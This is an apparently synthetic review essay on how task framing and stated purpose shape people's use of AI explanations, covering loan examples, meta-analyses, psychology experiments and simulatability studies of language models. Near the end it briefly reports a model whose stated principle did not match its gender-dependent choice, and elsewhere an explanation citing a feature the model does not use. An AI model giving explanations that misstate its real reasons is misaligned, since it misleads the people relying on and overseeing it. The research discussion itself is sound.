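# How stated purpose and task framing shape people's use of AI explanations

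## AI explanations and what users are told to do with them

An AI explanation is information that accompanies an AI system's output and is meant to tell a person how or why the system produced it. MYCIN, a medical advice program of the 1970s, already had a component for explaining its recommendations (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*). Most research since then has developed methods for producing explanations, and much less has studied what people do with them. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that only about a fifth of evaluations in the field involve human subjects. In experiments with human subjects, what people get out of an explanation depends partly on what the researchers said it was for and on the task they gave people to do with it.

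A small invented example will help. A bank has a model, meaning a program that has learned from the records of past borrowers to turn facts about an applicant into a prediction. An applicant named Dana asks for a loan. The model puts her chance of repaying late at 35%. The average for all applicants is 20% and the bank's cut-off is 30%, so the loan officer's screen reads "late repayment". Below the prediction is a chart:

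| Input | Effect on predicted chance of late repayment |
|---|---|
| One missed payment last year | +12 points |
| High debt relative to income | +8 points |
| Part-time work | +4 points |
| Eight years at the same address | −6 points |
| Income | −3 points |

This is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. In a popular version called SHAP, the scores add up to the difference between the average prediction and this case's prediction, here 15 points.

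The bank could explain the same prediction in other ways. It could show similar examples, such as three past borrowers with files like Dana's and how each repaid. It could show concept scores, which rate a case on ideas that people have words for ("recent financial strain: high"). These are most useful with images, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Or it could give written reasons, a few sentences that now usually come from a language model. Some studies also use counterfactuals, which describe a change to the input that would have flipped the output.

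Any of these explanations can be wrong about the model. Martens and colleagues describe a credit explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model does not use it.

### One chart, four jobs

Suppose four people receive Dana's file and her chart, each with a different instruction.

In a simulation task (some papers call it a "proxy task"), a person has to predict the AI's answer without seeing it. In Dana's case, the person starts from 20%, adds up the bars to get 35%, sees that this is over the cut-off and answers "late". The answer is scored against the model's output, regardless of whether that output is sensible or whether Dana would really repay late.

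Another person has to decide on the loan. In a decision task like this, people make their own decision and may use the AI's advice and explanation as they like. The correct response depends on Dana. Suppose her file contains a letter in which another lender admits that it recorded the missed payment by mistake. The longest bar in the chart then rests on an error, and without it the prediction would drop to roughly 23%, under the cut-off. The chart is useful here because it points to the one entry worth checking. In the simulation task, the letter would have been a distraction, because the model still counts the missed payment.

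The person who has to check for gender bias can more or less ignore the total. Gender is a protected feature, a trait on which the law restricts decisions, and it isn't in the chart. But part-time work is, and because more women than men work part time in most countries, it may act as a proxy feature, an unprotected input that correlates with a protected one. The 4-point bar for part-time work hardly matters for the loan, since Dana would still be at about 31% without it, but it is the most interesting part of the chart for someone checking for bias. That person would also want to see how the model treats comparable men and women, and to know who chose what to display, because the bar alone doesn't settle the question. Martens and colleagues describe a lender that tells a rejected applicant about income and job tenure but withholds another true counterfactual, that she would have got the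 loan if she had been a man.

The last person has to judge whether the bank should use the model at all. Dana's case alone isn't enough for that judgement, which requires error rates over many cases and some idea of whether the inputs are reliable. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) write in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* that when engineers give managers a ranked list of influential variables, the engineers tend to believe they have supplied a transparent rationale, but the managers still want to know why one variable outranks another and whether they can trust the data under all operating conditions.

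Rong and colleagues sorted 97 papers with user studies by what the researchers had measured. The measures included how well people predicted the model's output, how well they made decisions with AI help, and whether they detected undesired behaviour such as discrimination. They also included trust, which involves a willingness to let the model decide. Results differed by measure. People generally felt that they understood a model better with an explanation, but objective tests of their understanding gave mixed results.

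### What changes when the instructions change

An experimenter who rewrites the instructions can change at least four things, and can easily change several at once. The first is the stated purpose, which is what users are told an explanation is for or may reveal, such as "this chart will help you understand the prediction" or "this chart can show whether the model treats women and men alike". The second is the task, such as deciding on loans or auditing the model. The third is payment, which may be a flat fee or a bonus for each correct answer. This matters if people weigh the effort of reading a chart against what they stand to gain from it. The fourth is disclosure, in which the researchers tell users outright that the model is biased, or that part-time work stands in for gender.

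In a hypothetical study, one group decides on loans for a flat fee. The other group is told that the model penalises part-time workers and that the chart can expose this, and it earns a bonus for every biased case it reports. If the second group finds more bias, researchers can't tell which change caused the difference.

Published papers don't always give enough detail about the conditions participants worked under. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed 74 papers on people working with AI and coded the conditions behind 370 results. For 141 of those results, they found no information about incentives.

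These effects differ from the "framing effect" made famous by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same outcome is presented as a gain or a loss. For example, a loan officer might approve Dana after reading "65% chance of paying on time" but refuse her after reading "35% chance of paying late." The facts and the job are the same in both cases, so at least one decision is a mistake. Task framing, the way the instructions describe the user's job, can change what counts as a correct answer. A new stated purpose may leave the job unchanged, but it gives users information about what the chart can do, so they can reasonably look at a different bar.

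### Three outcomes, and two ways to misuse advice

Experiments measure three main outcomes. Engagement is how much attention a person pays to an explanation. Researchers measure it by counting requests and clicks, timing the reading, or asking questions that only an attentive reader could answer. Bias detection is whether the person notices that a model treats some group unfairly. A good measure of it also counts false alarms, because someone who calls every model biased will catch all the biased ones. Decision quality is how good the final decisions are, usually measured as the share that are correct. People who do well on one outcome may do poorly on another. For example, a loan officer could study an explanation for two minutes, notice the model's bias against part-time workers, and still make the wrong decision about a loan.

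Decision quality needs a closer look, because a single accuracy figure can hide a lot. Here are invented counts for a loan officer who handles 100 applications with an AI that is right 80 times:

| | AI's output is right (80 cases) | AI's output is wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer accepts it | 72 | 12 |
| Officer rejects it | 8 | 8 |

Overreliance means accepting the AI's output when it is wrong, which the officer did in 12 of 20 such cases (60%). Underreliance means rejecting the output when it is right, which the officer did in 8 of 80 such cases (10%). Appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones, which the officer did in 72 + 8 = 80 cases. Each case has only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong output means choosing the right one. The officer therefore decided 80% of cases correctly, the same as the AI would have alone.

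If adding a chart makes the officer more trusting across the board, she might accept 78 of the right outputs and 18 of the wrong ones. Her accuracy would still be 78 + 2 = 80%, but her overreliance would rise from 60% to 90%. A paper that reported only accuracy would show no effect from the chart.

The officer may have agreed with some of those 12 wrong outputs because she would have made the same mistake on her own. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore uses a stricter definition, counting overreliance only when a person first gave the right answer and then switched to the AI's wrong one. When the person and the AI agree from the start, reliance can't be inferred. Applying this definition requires collecting an answer before the AI's advice appears, which most experiments haven't done. Of the 370 results that Berger and colleagues coded, 236 came from conditions where people saw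 the AI's output while deciding, and 114 from conditions where they answered first.

### The average effect of adding an explanation

Explanations like Dana's chart are meant to help people catch the model's mistakes without rejecting its good advice. Early results were discouraging. Alufaisan and Marusich (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared people given no AI help, a prediction alone, or a prediction with an explanation. Predictions tended to raise accuracy, but there was no conclusive evidence that adding explanations had any further meaningful effect.

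In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled the studies they could find. Only 11 comparisons tested AI help with explanations against the same kind of help without them. The average difference was 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30), which is compatible with either a modest benefit or modest harm.

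The best-known synthesis is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. It reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between the average score of people working with AI and the average score of a baseline, divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. People with AI did clearly better than people working alone (g = 0.64, interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). Researchers call it synergy when the combination beats this second, harder baseline.

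Explanations made no significant difference to synergy (−0.25 with them, −0.21 without) or to the gain over unaided humans (0.62 with them, 0.65 without). Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might put less emphasis on explanations and more on how to divide the work.

This meta-analysis covers 74 papers containing 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because an experiment with several conditions or measures produces several. Berger and colleagues use "studies" to mean the 74 papers, while other accounts use it to mean the 106 experiments. In the original analysis, 142 of the effect sizes come from conditions with explanations and 228 from conditions without, but Berger and colleagues count 172 with explanations.

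A more serious weakness is that the comparison is largely between different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had harder tasks or weaker models. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, reduces this problem by including only experiments with a proper control group and different people in each condition. From 27 articles and about 7,700 participants, he estimates that adding an explanation to an AI's prediction improves performance by 0.09 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.16). If people's accuracy scores varied with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that would be a gain of less than one point. The true effect may be smaller, because the estimate falls to 0.07 and the interval includes zero when experiments at high risk of bias are excluded. The estimates for feature attributions (0.11), similar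 examples (0.07) and counterfactuals (−0.02) did not differ significantly.

The average benefit of explanations is probably very small or zero, at least for classification decisions. Haag excluded experiments in which people predicted the model's output, and he counted only accuracy, so his result doesn't show whether explanations help people find bias.

When people have AI explanations, synergy may depend on whether they also get feedback. In the re-analysis by Berger and colleagues, it was −0.31 when people with explanations never learned whether their answers were right, and +0.30 when they did. The positive estimate rests on 24 effect sizes from four papers, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments varied feedback directly, so I think one that does is worth running.

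Results may also differ with newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, and found larger gains over unaided humans where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). That analysis is exploratory, and its baseline is people working without AI, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation. Fluent written explanations are also not certain to work better than bar charts. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of participants who saw only a prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral written explanations and lower with the least and most persuasive versions.

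An average near zero could mean that explanations rarely contain anything useful for the decision. Formal measures such as the one in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) can test this. It could also mean that people had no particular reason to look for the useful information in the explanations. The meta-analyses can't distinguish between these possibilities. Vaccaro and colleagues coded the type of task, the type of AI and the participants' expertise, among other things, and Haag compared kinds of explanation and risk of bias. Neither coded what the experimenters had told people the explanation was for.

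## Why a person's goal changes which explanation seems good

Philosophers and psychologists had reasons to think that an explanation's purpose matters long before these meta-analyses. In 1980 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that a why-question is incomplete until the context settles what the asker is contrasting the fact with and what kind of answer would be relevant. For example, it is true both that blood circulates because the heart pumps it and that it circulates to bring oxygen to the tissues, but a surgeon repairing a heart valve has more use for the first explanation.

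Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations*, tested whether ordinary people judge explanations by their "contextual utility", meaning how well an explanation supports the inferences that a person's current task calls for. Earlier experiments had changed people's background knowledge, or the question itself, along with the context. The researchers kept those fixed and changed the task.

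### Four answers to one question

Their participants, recruited online, read about 16 invented organisms and devices. One was the glenta, an ocean microorganism. Light-seeking receptors control its motion and make it rise to the surface by day, where it replenishes its oxygen. The question was always about the middle step, in this case why a particular specimen rises to the surface during the day. Participants saw one of four answers and rated it from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good):

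- **By category** ("formal"): it is a glenta, and glentas rise to the surface during the day.
- **By cause** ("mechanistic"): light-seeking receptors control its motion.
- **By function** ("teleological"): rising helps it replenish its oxygen.
- **Circular**: some things can rise to the surface.

In the first experiment, 412 people rated explanations. Three of the four groups learned that after each rating they would have to guess whether a new organism or device behaved the same way. Each of these groups expected a different clue for that guess: whether the new item was of the same kind, had the same internal parts and processes, or had the same needs or purpose. The fourth group only rated explanations. Everyone read the same descriptions, so all four groups had the same information about the organisms and devices.

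| Clue people expected to use | Explanation by category | Explanation by cause | Explanation by function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 4.03 | 7.46 | 7.27 |
| Cause | 3.64 | 7.44 | 6.57 |
| Function | 3.52 | 6.64 | 7.49 |
| No guessing task | 3.04 | 6.76 | 7.22 |

For each kind of explanation, the group whose task it matched gave higher ratings than the average of the other two guessing groups. The differences were about 0.45 points for category, 0.39 for cause and 0.57 for function, or roughly a quarter to a third of a standard deviation, and all three were statistically significant.

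The effect in the table was limited. Explanations by category were rated well below the other two kinds, even by people who were about to make guesses from category. People expecting a category clue liked explanations by cause just as much as people expecting a cause clue did, so the gain for cause comes entirely from the lower rating in the function group. Vasilyeva and colleagues suggest that thinking about causes and thinking about functions compete, so a task can make the mismatched kind of explanation look worse as well as making the matching kind look better. Comparisons with the fourth group didn't consistently show which of these happens.

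The second experiment cast 496 people as museum assistants who had to work out how to group the exhibits, what produces their features, or what those features are for. Someone who asks why a refrigerator lowers its temperature when food is about to spoil might mean "rather than doing nothing" or "rather than sounding an alarm", and a new task could change which question people think they are answering. To rule this out, the researchers spelled out the contrast in the question, "as opposed to not lowering its temperature". The effect persisted for cause and function, but was not significant for category. Causal explanations received an average rating of 7.29 from people looking for causes and 6.19 from people looking for functions. One weakness is that the researchers excluded another 317 people, 39% of those who took part, for failing a memory check.

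### Learning what an explanation is useful for

The third experiment comes closest to varying a stated purpose. Some of its 246 participants played a guessing game about devices such as the refrigerator. Before each guess they could reveal one clue, either a cause (does it have the special sensor?) or a function (does it keep food fresh for longer?). They then saw how often guesses had succeeded with each kind of clue. For half of these players the success rate was 90–95% with causes and 55–60% with functions, and for the other half it was the reverse. All players had the same task, and only the information about which kind of clue was more useful differed.

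Players who had learned that causes were useful rated explanations by cause 7.97 on average, compared with 6.78 among players who had learned that functions were useful. This difference was larger than in the first experiment. But ratings of explanations by function barely differed (6.13 when functions were useful, 5.95 when they weren't), and both averages were well below the 7.17 from people who had played no game.

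To check whether the guessing game had simply drawn attention to causes, the researchers had other participants play a shopping game. It made causes or functions stand out without making them useful, by asking which feature was harder or easier to remember. The shopping game steered people's choices even more strongly than the guessing game did, but it barely changed their ratings of explanations. If that result holds, telling users what a bar in a chart is good for may help them more than highlighting it. The evidence is weak, though, because the direct test of whether the two games had different effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.098).

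Participants might also have guessed what the researchers wanted and answered accordingly. At the end of the third experiment, they rated how plausible seven possible aims of the study were. The true aim was not among the aims they rated most plausible, and those who found it plausible did not show a larger effect.

Vasilyeva and colleagues discuss a conflicting result from a 2010 study by Chin-Parker and Bradner, in which context changed the explanations people produced but not how they rated explanations. Vasilyeva's team attributes the difference in results to method, since participants in the 2010 study had to explain a video clip in general terms and had already written their own explanations before rating any.

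Later psychological work has mostly supported the link between usefulness and approval. A review by Lombrozo and Liquin (2023), *Explanation Is Effective Because It Is Selective*, concludes that people find explanations more satisfying when they think the explanations support useful learning, although they can be wrong about whether they do. *Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations*, which had 766 participants across two studies, found that people relied on simplicity more when their goal was accuracy than when it was efficiency, even though one might expect people in a hurry to favour simple explanations.

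### Six uses for an AI explanation

None of these experiments involved AI. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, took the idea to AI explanations with a survey. They described six situations in which someone might want one:

- improving the model, for example by debugging it
- assessing what the AI can and can't do, before relying on it
- making a decision with the AI's help
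- adjusting how the system works with one's own data
- learning about the subject, such as investing
- auditing the model, for example for compliance with the law

For each situation, participants rated the importance of 12 properties on a five-point scale. These included faithfulness (the explanation is true to how the AI works), completeness (it covers everything the AI uses), comprehensibility, and "translucence" (it makes its limits clear).

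The sample was small. It consisted of 35 specialists in explainable AI, nearly all of them researchers, and 32 online workers who owned financial assets. Each specialist considered one of five applications, such as loans, hiring or medical diagnosis. The online workers all considered an investment adviser, and skipped the situation about improving the model because few of them would have had any relevant experience. These are the average ratings from both groups together for three of the situations, which resemble three of the jobs that people might do with Dana's chart:

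| Property | Making a decision | Assessing what the AI can do | Auditing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.22 | 4.10 | 4.66 |
| Completeness | 3.34 | 3.45 | 4.28 |
| Comprehensibility | 4.07 | 4.24 | 3.60 |
| Help with choosing an action | 3.97 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| Fit with personal needs | 3.58 | 3.94 | 2.87 |

The clearest difference was in completeness, which ranked among the most important properties for an audit and near the bottom for a decision. This makes sense in Dana's case, where the loan officer can manage with the two or three inputs that drove the prediction, but an auditor has to worry about whatever the chart leaves out. Auditors also seemed more willing to accept an explanation that was hard to follow. One specialist said completeness matters more "when I need an understanding of the whole system".

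Some preferences hardly depended on the situation. People rated faithfulness highest overall, and they always wanted to know how certain the AI was and where the explanation might fail. Novelty and brevity stayed near the bottom. Similarly, in the psychology experiments, the task raised or lowered the ratings of explanations without changing their broad ranking.

Specialists and end users differed in their general preferences, but not significantly in how their priorities changed from one situation to another. For adjusting a system, end users rated personalisation at 4.09 and specialists at 2.94. For making a decision, specialists rated interactivity, the ability to answer follow-up questions, highest (4.29), while end users ranked it seventh (3.81). Liao and colleagues suggest that end users may want a suitable explanation from the start rather than the chance to ask for one.

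There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. Most participants rated all the situations one after another, which can encourage them to make their answers differ. The evidence that specialists' priorities depended on the situation is also modest (p = 0.038). The F statistic printed beside that p-value is far too large for it and identical to the one for another effect, so at least one of the figures is probably a misprint. Finally, participants were saying what they thought would matter in a described situation, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that such opinions may not match how people respond when they actually have to do the job.

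### When the AI's answer is a surprise

A person's reason for consulting an explanation can change even when the task stays the same. For *EUCA*, a framework for designing explanations for people without technical training, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 members of the public around Vancouver. The interviews used four imagined tasks: pricing a house, checking one's risk of diabetes, deciding whether to buy a self-driving car, and preparing for a biology exam with a bird-recognition tool. Within each task, storyboards gave different reasons for wanting an explanation. The 11 reasons included detecting bias, learning from the AI, improving the predicted outcome, and dealing with an expected or unexpected prediction.

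The researchers first asked participants whether they needed an explanation and what it should contain. They then laid out cards showing 12 forms of information, such as feature attributions, similar examples, decision rules and the AI's accuracy. Participants picked and ranked the cards that suited each reason for wanting an explanation.

When the AI agreed with them, some participants were satisfied with the prediction alone. One said she would "not even waste my time" on an explanation. Others still wanted one, but for a different use. A house seller might want a list of reasons to show a buyer who thought the price was too high, and someone might want to know what to change after the AI confirmed their fear of diabetes.

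When the AI disagreed with them, most participants wanted to know why. Many asked for the key features behind the prediction so that they could compare the AI's reasoning with their own and find where the two differed. They could then check whether the AI lacked a fact they knew. But some participants who felt sure of their own judgement lost trust in the AI and would have ignored its explanation, and others would have gone to a human expert.

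People asked for different information depending on why they wanted an explanation. Those worried about bias asked whether the training data included people like them. Those who wanted to lower their diabetes risk looked for features they could control. Some of them thought feature attributions showed what causes diabetes, when they only show what the model relied on.

Jin and colleagues did not isolate the effect of a person's reason for wanting an explanation. Safety came up only with the car and learning only with the birds, so differences between those reasons could be differences between the tasks. Unexpected predictions came up in all four tasks, but a surprising prediction changes more than the user's purpose, because it is also evidence that either the user or the AI has made a mistake. Some participants also chose a card for the facts printed on it rather than the form of explanation.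 For the goals that involved checking the AI, the researchers found no definite pattern in which forms people chose, and they warn designers against using the card counts as a recipe.

More recent studies also find that preferences vary with circumstances. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) compared causal and counterfactual explanations in smart environments, such as homes with automated devices, and found no strong overall preference for either. People preferred counterfactuals when they wanted to change the situation, especially if the explanation described something they could act on. They preferred causal explanations when they were short of time. Users expressed their own wishes rather than being assigned goals by the researchers, so those who wanted change may also have differed in other ways.

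*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used a survey with written scenarios to compare six styles of explanation for AI decisions such as loan refusals and medical diagnoses. Preferences depended on the application and on the person. Liao and colleagues had found no significant effect of the application among their specialists, but with only about seven people for each application, they could easily have missed one. Ahn and colleagues varied the application but did not specify the goal of the person the AI was making a decision about.

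### A high rating is not a better decision

These studies don't test whether giving users the explanation that fits their goal makes them read it more closely or decide better. Participants in the psychology experiments had to rate every explanation they were shown, and the EUCA interviewers walked people through the cards, so nobody could skip an explanation they would have skipped at work.

Vasilyeva and colleagues collected a guess after each rating in their first experiment, but only to keep people focused on the task, and they did not analyse these decisions. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) adds to the evidence that preferences need not match objective outcomes.

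For simple instructions, ratings may be a better guide. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026) scored route explanations by simulating a partly informed listener who followed them. People rated explanations as more helpful when they led the simulated listener to the goal reliably and by a short path. But that listener always followed the directions, whereas a loan officer can ignore Dana's chart.

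## Predicting the AI's answer or making one's own decision

A loan officer with a dozen files to get through may read the AI's answer, "late repayment", and never look at Dana's chart. Someone who has to predict that answer can't see it, and so has much more reason to study the chart. Researchers often test explanations with prediction tasks of this kind, called simulation tasks, and assume that the results carry over to decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* by running both kinds of task with the same material.

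### The same meals, two questions

People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, looked at 24 photographs of meals. For each meal, a simulated AI decided whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. The researchers set the AI to be right for 18 meals and wrong for 6.

The AI gave two kinds of explanation. Example-based explanations showed photographs of four other meals that the AI had categorised as similar. Rule-based explanations listed only the ingredients that the AI had recognised as the main nutrients, so participants had to know for themselves that, say, avocado is fatty. Either kind could expose a mistake. In one case, a participant could compare the plate with the four examples and discover that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. In another, the list included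 avocados and bacon when the plate held apples and beets.

In the simulation task, participants predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, they gave their own answers, most of them after seeing the AI's. The researchers analysed data from 183 people in the simulation task and 102 in the decision task. Of those 102, 65 saw explanations, 19 saw only the AI's answers, and 18 had no AI help. Everyone who saw explanations had one kind for half of the plates and the other kind for the rest, and then compared the two as if they came from different AIs.

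| Task | Measure | Example-based | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Simulation | Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Simulation | Predicted the AI correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Decision | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Decision | Preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Decision | Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision | Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

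People who predicted the AI's answers trusted the example-based version more and preferred it, while people who made their own decisions trusted and preferred the rule-based one. These differences were statistically significant in both tasks, though only barely for preference in the decision task (p = 0.05).

The simulation scores also did not predict the results of the decision task. People predicted the AI equally well with either kind of explanation, even on plates where the explanation contained a mistake (40% with examples, 41% with rules). But when people made their own decisions, overreliance, or accepting the AI's mistakes, was 37% with examples and 52% with rules, although people liked the AI with rules better. Examples had no such advantage on plates where the AI was right, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation.

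Either kind of explanation seemed to improve accuracy, which was 74% with explanations, 68% with the AI's answers alone and 46% without AI. The evidence for the difference between 74% and 68% is weaker than the p-value of 0.02 suggests, because the test treats about 2,000 answers as independent when they came from 84 people.

Buçinca and colleagues explain the reversal in terms of mental effort, which people tend to avoid unless something makes it necessary or worthwhile. Participants in the simulation task found the rule-based AI slightly more demanding to understand (2.94 out of 5, against 2.79). They suspect that people who had to think about the explanations preferred the easier kind, while people in the decision task could skip the thinking, follow the rule-based AI's advice, and perhaps take its harder explanations as a sign of competence. This is a conjecture, because participants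 in the decision task weren't asked about mental demand.

### Other differences between the experiments

The reversal itself is probably real. The share of people who preferred examples differed by 25 percentage points between the two experiments. Buçinca and colleagues don't report a direct statistical comparison, but a rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% interval of 11 to 39 points for the difference. They also repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results.

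It is much less clear that the instruction caused the reversal. The researchers recruited separately for the two experiments instead of randomly assigning people to a task. They paid $2 for the simulation task, which took about 7 minutes, and $5 for the decision task, which took about 10. The explanations were also worded differently, because those in the decision task included the AI's answer. For example, they introduced the four photographs as meals that "do (not) have X% or more fat". That difference is hard to avoid, since including the answer in the simulation task would reveal what participants were asked to predict.

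Another difference between the tasks was avoidable and may matter more. Only people in the simulation task saw the true fat content of every meal. The researchers showed it so that the task would measure how well people understood the AI rather than how much they knew about nutrition. However, it also let participants predict the AI's answer without using the explanation, by comparing the true fat content with the cut-off and assuming the AI would be right. This strategy would have scored about 75%, because that is how often the AI was right, whereas participants averaged 64%.

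This casts some doubt on the claim by Buçinca and colleagues that people can't do the simulation task without thinking analytically about the explanations. Participants may have studied the explanations and drawn the wrong conclusions, or many may not have paid much attention. The scores are consistent with both possibilities. The true fat content also gave people in the simulation task more evidence about the AI's mistakes when they rated their trust in the AI.

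The two experiments are good evidence that a designer shouldn't choose an explanation for a decision task based on a simulation study. But they don't isolate the effect of telling people to predict the AI's answer rather than make their own decision. An experiment that did so would randomly assign people to predict or decide, pay everyone the same and hide the true fat content from everyone.

### Thinking aloud

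Buçinca and colleagues also ran the decision task in person with 11 people, mostly graduate students, who thought aloud as they worked. Eight preferred the example-based AI, nine said they trusted its explanations more, and ten found them easier to understand. Although they were making their own decisions, their preferences resembled those of participants in the online simulation task.

The researchers think that having to talk about an explanation forces people to pay attention to it. If so, asking people to think aloud, a standard way to find out how they use a system, changes how they use it.

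A sample of eleven people is too small to establish that. If people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as eight to three would occur in about 23% of such samples. These participants also differed from the online workers in education and age, and they had a researcher in the room. The account also doesn't fit one observation well, because closer attention should have made participants better at catching the AI's mistakes. Many said that mistakes were easier to spot with examples, yet they agreed with the AI's wrong answers more often when it gave examples, which is the opposite of the online result.

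A later think-aloud study found no general preference for examples. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning, to judge either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or, from a short biography, what job someone had. Each participant used feature attributions for some cases and examples for others. Eleven preferred the feature attributions, ten preferred the examples and five were neutral. This doesn't support the account by Buçinca and colleagues, but it doesn't refute it either, since a feature attribution is not a list of ingredients.

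Thinking aloud did not prevent overreliance either. Participants first answered every case without AI, so the researchers could see when the AI led participants to abandon a correct answer. In the biography task, people who were right at first about a case the AI got wrong kept the right answer 75% of the time with examples, but only 41% of the time with feature attributions. These percentages come from 20 and 17 decisions, and Chen and colleagues describe their numerical analysis as exploratory.

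Overall accuracy with examples was about 71% in both tasks, compared with 61% and 64% with feature attributions. The AI alone was right in 62.5% of these cases. Seven of the 11 people who preferred feature attributions did better with examples, so preference was again a poor guide to performance. Unlike the food photographs, however, these examples showed what the AI had predicted for two similar people along with the true answers. A participant who saw that the AI had been wrong about both had an obvious reason to doubt it.

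### Predicting a language model from its explanations

Simulation tests have become popular for language models, whose stated reasons for an answer may not reflect how they reached it. Many of these tests use a design from Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. They measured how well people predicted a model's outputs, first without explanations and then with them, and took the difference. LIME, a feature attribution method, improved predictions for data in tables, but for text, no method clearly helped across both kinds of prediction test. People's ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them work out the model's response to a changed input.

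*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) used this design with GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The 28 volunteers were university students, most of whom used language models often. They saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a related follow-up question, then predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. In the second phase, they also saw an explanation that GPT-4 had written. The guidelines stressed that participants should guess what "the robot" would answer, even if they thought that answer was wrong.

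People's accuracy in predicting the model rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. The results for the seven types of follow-up question add up to about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but a gain this small could easily be chance. It could also come from practice, because no group went through both phases without explanations.

People's confidence that they could predict GPT-4 rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. This is different from confidence that GPT-4 is right. Still, the explanations made people feel that they understood the model's behaviour much better, though their predictions barely improved, if at all.

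Participants' written comments suggest why. Explanations helped when they included a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question, but were little use when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation didn't cover. They also sometimes misled people. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred from this that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, although the comparison didn't establish how GPT-4 would answer.

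Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions, and these seemed to benefit far more, with average gains of about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Unlike the human participants, the models could decline to guess, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer. With one set of follow-up questions and GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, the weaker model's overall accuracy rose from 36% to 66%, mostly because it guessed more often (77% of the time instead of 44%). When it guessed, its accuracy rose only from 81% to 85%.

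Newer models may explain themselves better. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer, after which five other models predicted its answer for a similar patient. The researchers divided the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

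(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The result ranged from 11% to 37%. The same formula gives about 5% for the people in Hong and Roth's study. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison, and Mayne and colleagues had no human participants, so it is unknown whether people would gain as much from the newer explanations.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved.

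Language models can replace human participants at lower cost, but they may not do the task in the intended way. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that labels biographies by profession. The predicting models often seemed to solve the classification problem themselves, a shortcut much like the one available to people who could see the true fat content of a meal. Explanations changed the models' predictions only slightly.

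Poché and colleagues then added an explicit instruction to simulate the classifier and kept everything else the same. The food experiments lacked this kind of controlled change in task framing, although the participants here were language models. The instruction generally lowered the scores.

### From predicting to deciding

A good simulation test can show whether an explanation contains information about the AI's behaviour that people can use when they try. To make a good decision, a person also has to choose to read the explanation and know enough about the case to recognise when the AI's reasoning is bad. Someone could predict the AI's answer about Dana correctly without finding out that the missed payment was a recording error.

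A low simulation score doesn't rule out a benefit either. The food photographs didn't help people predict the AI's answers, but people who saw them accepted fewer of its mistakes. An explanation may help someone notice an error in one answer without teaching them how the AI generally behaves.

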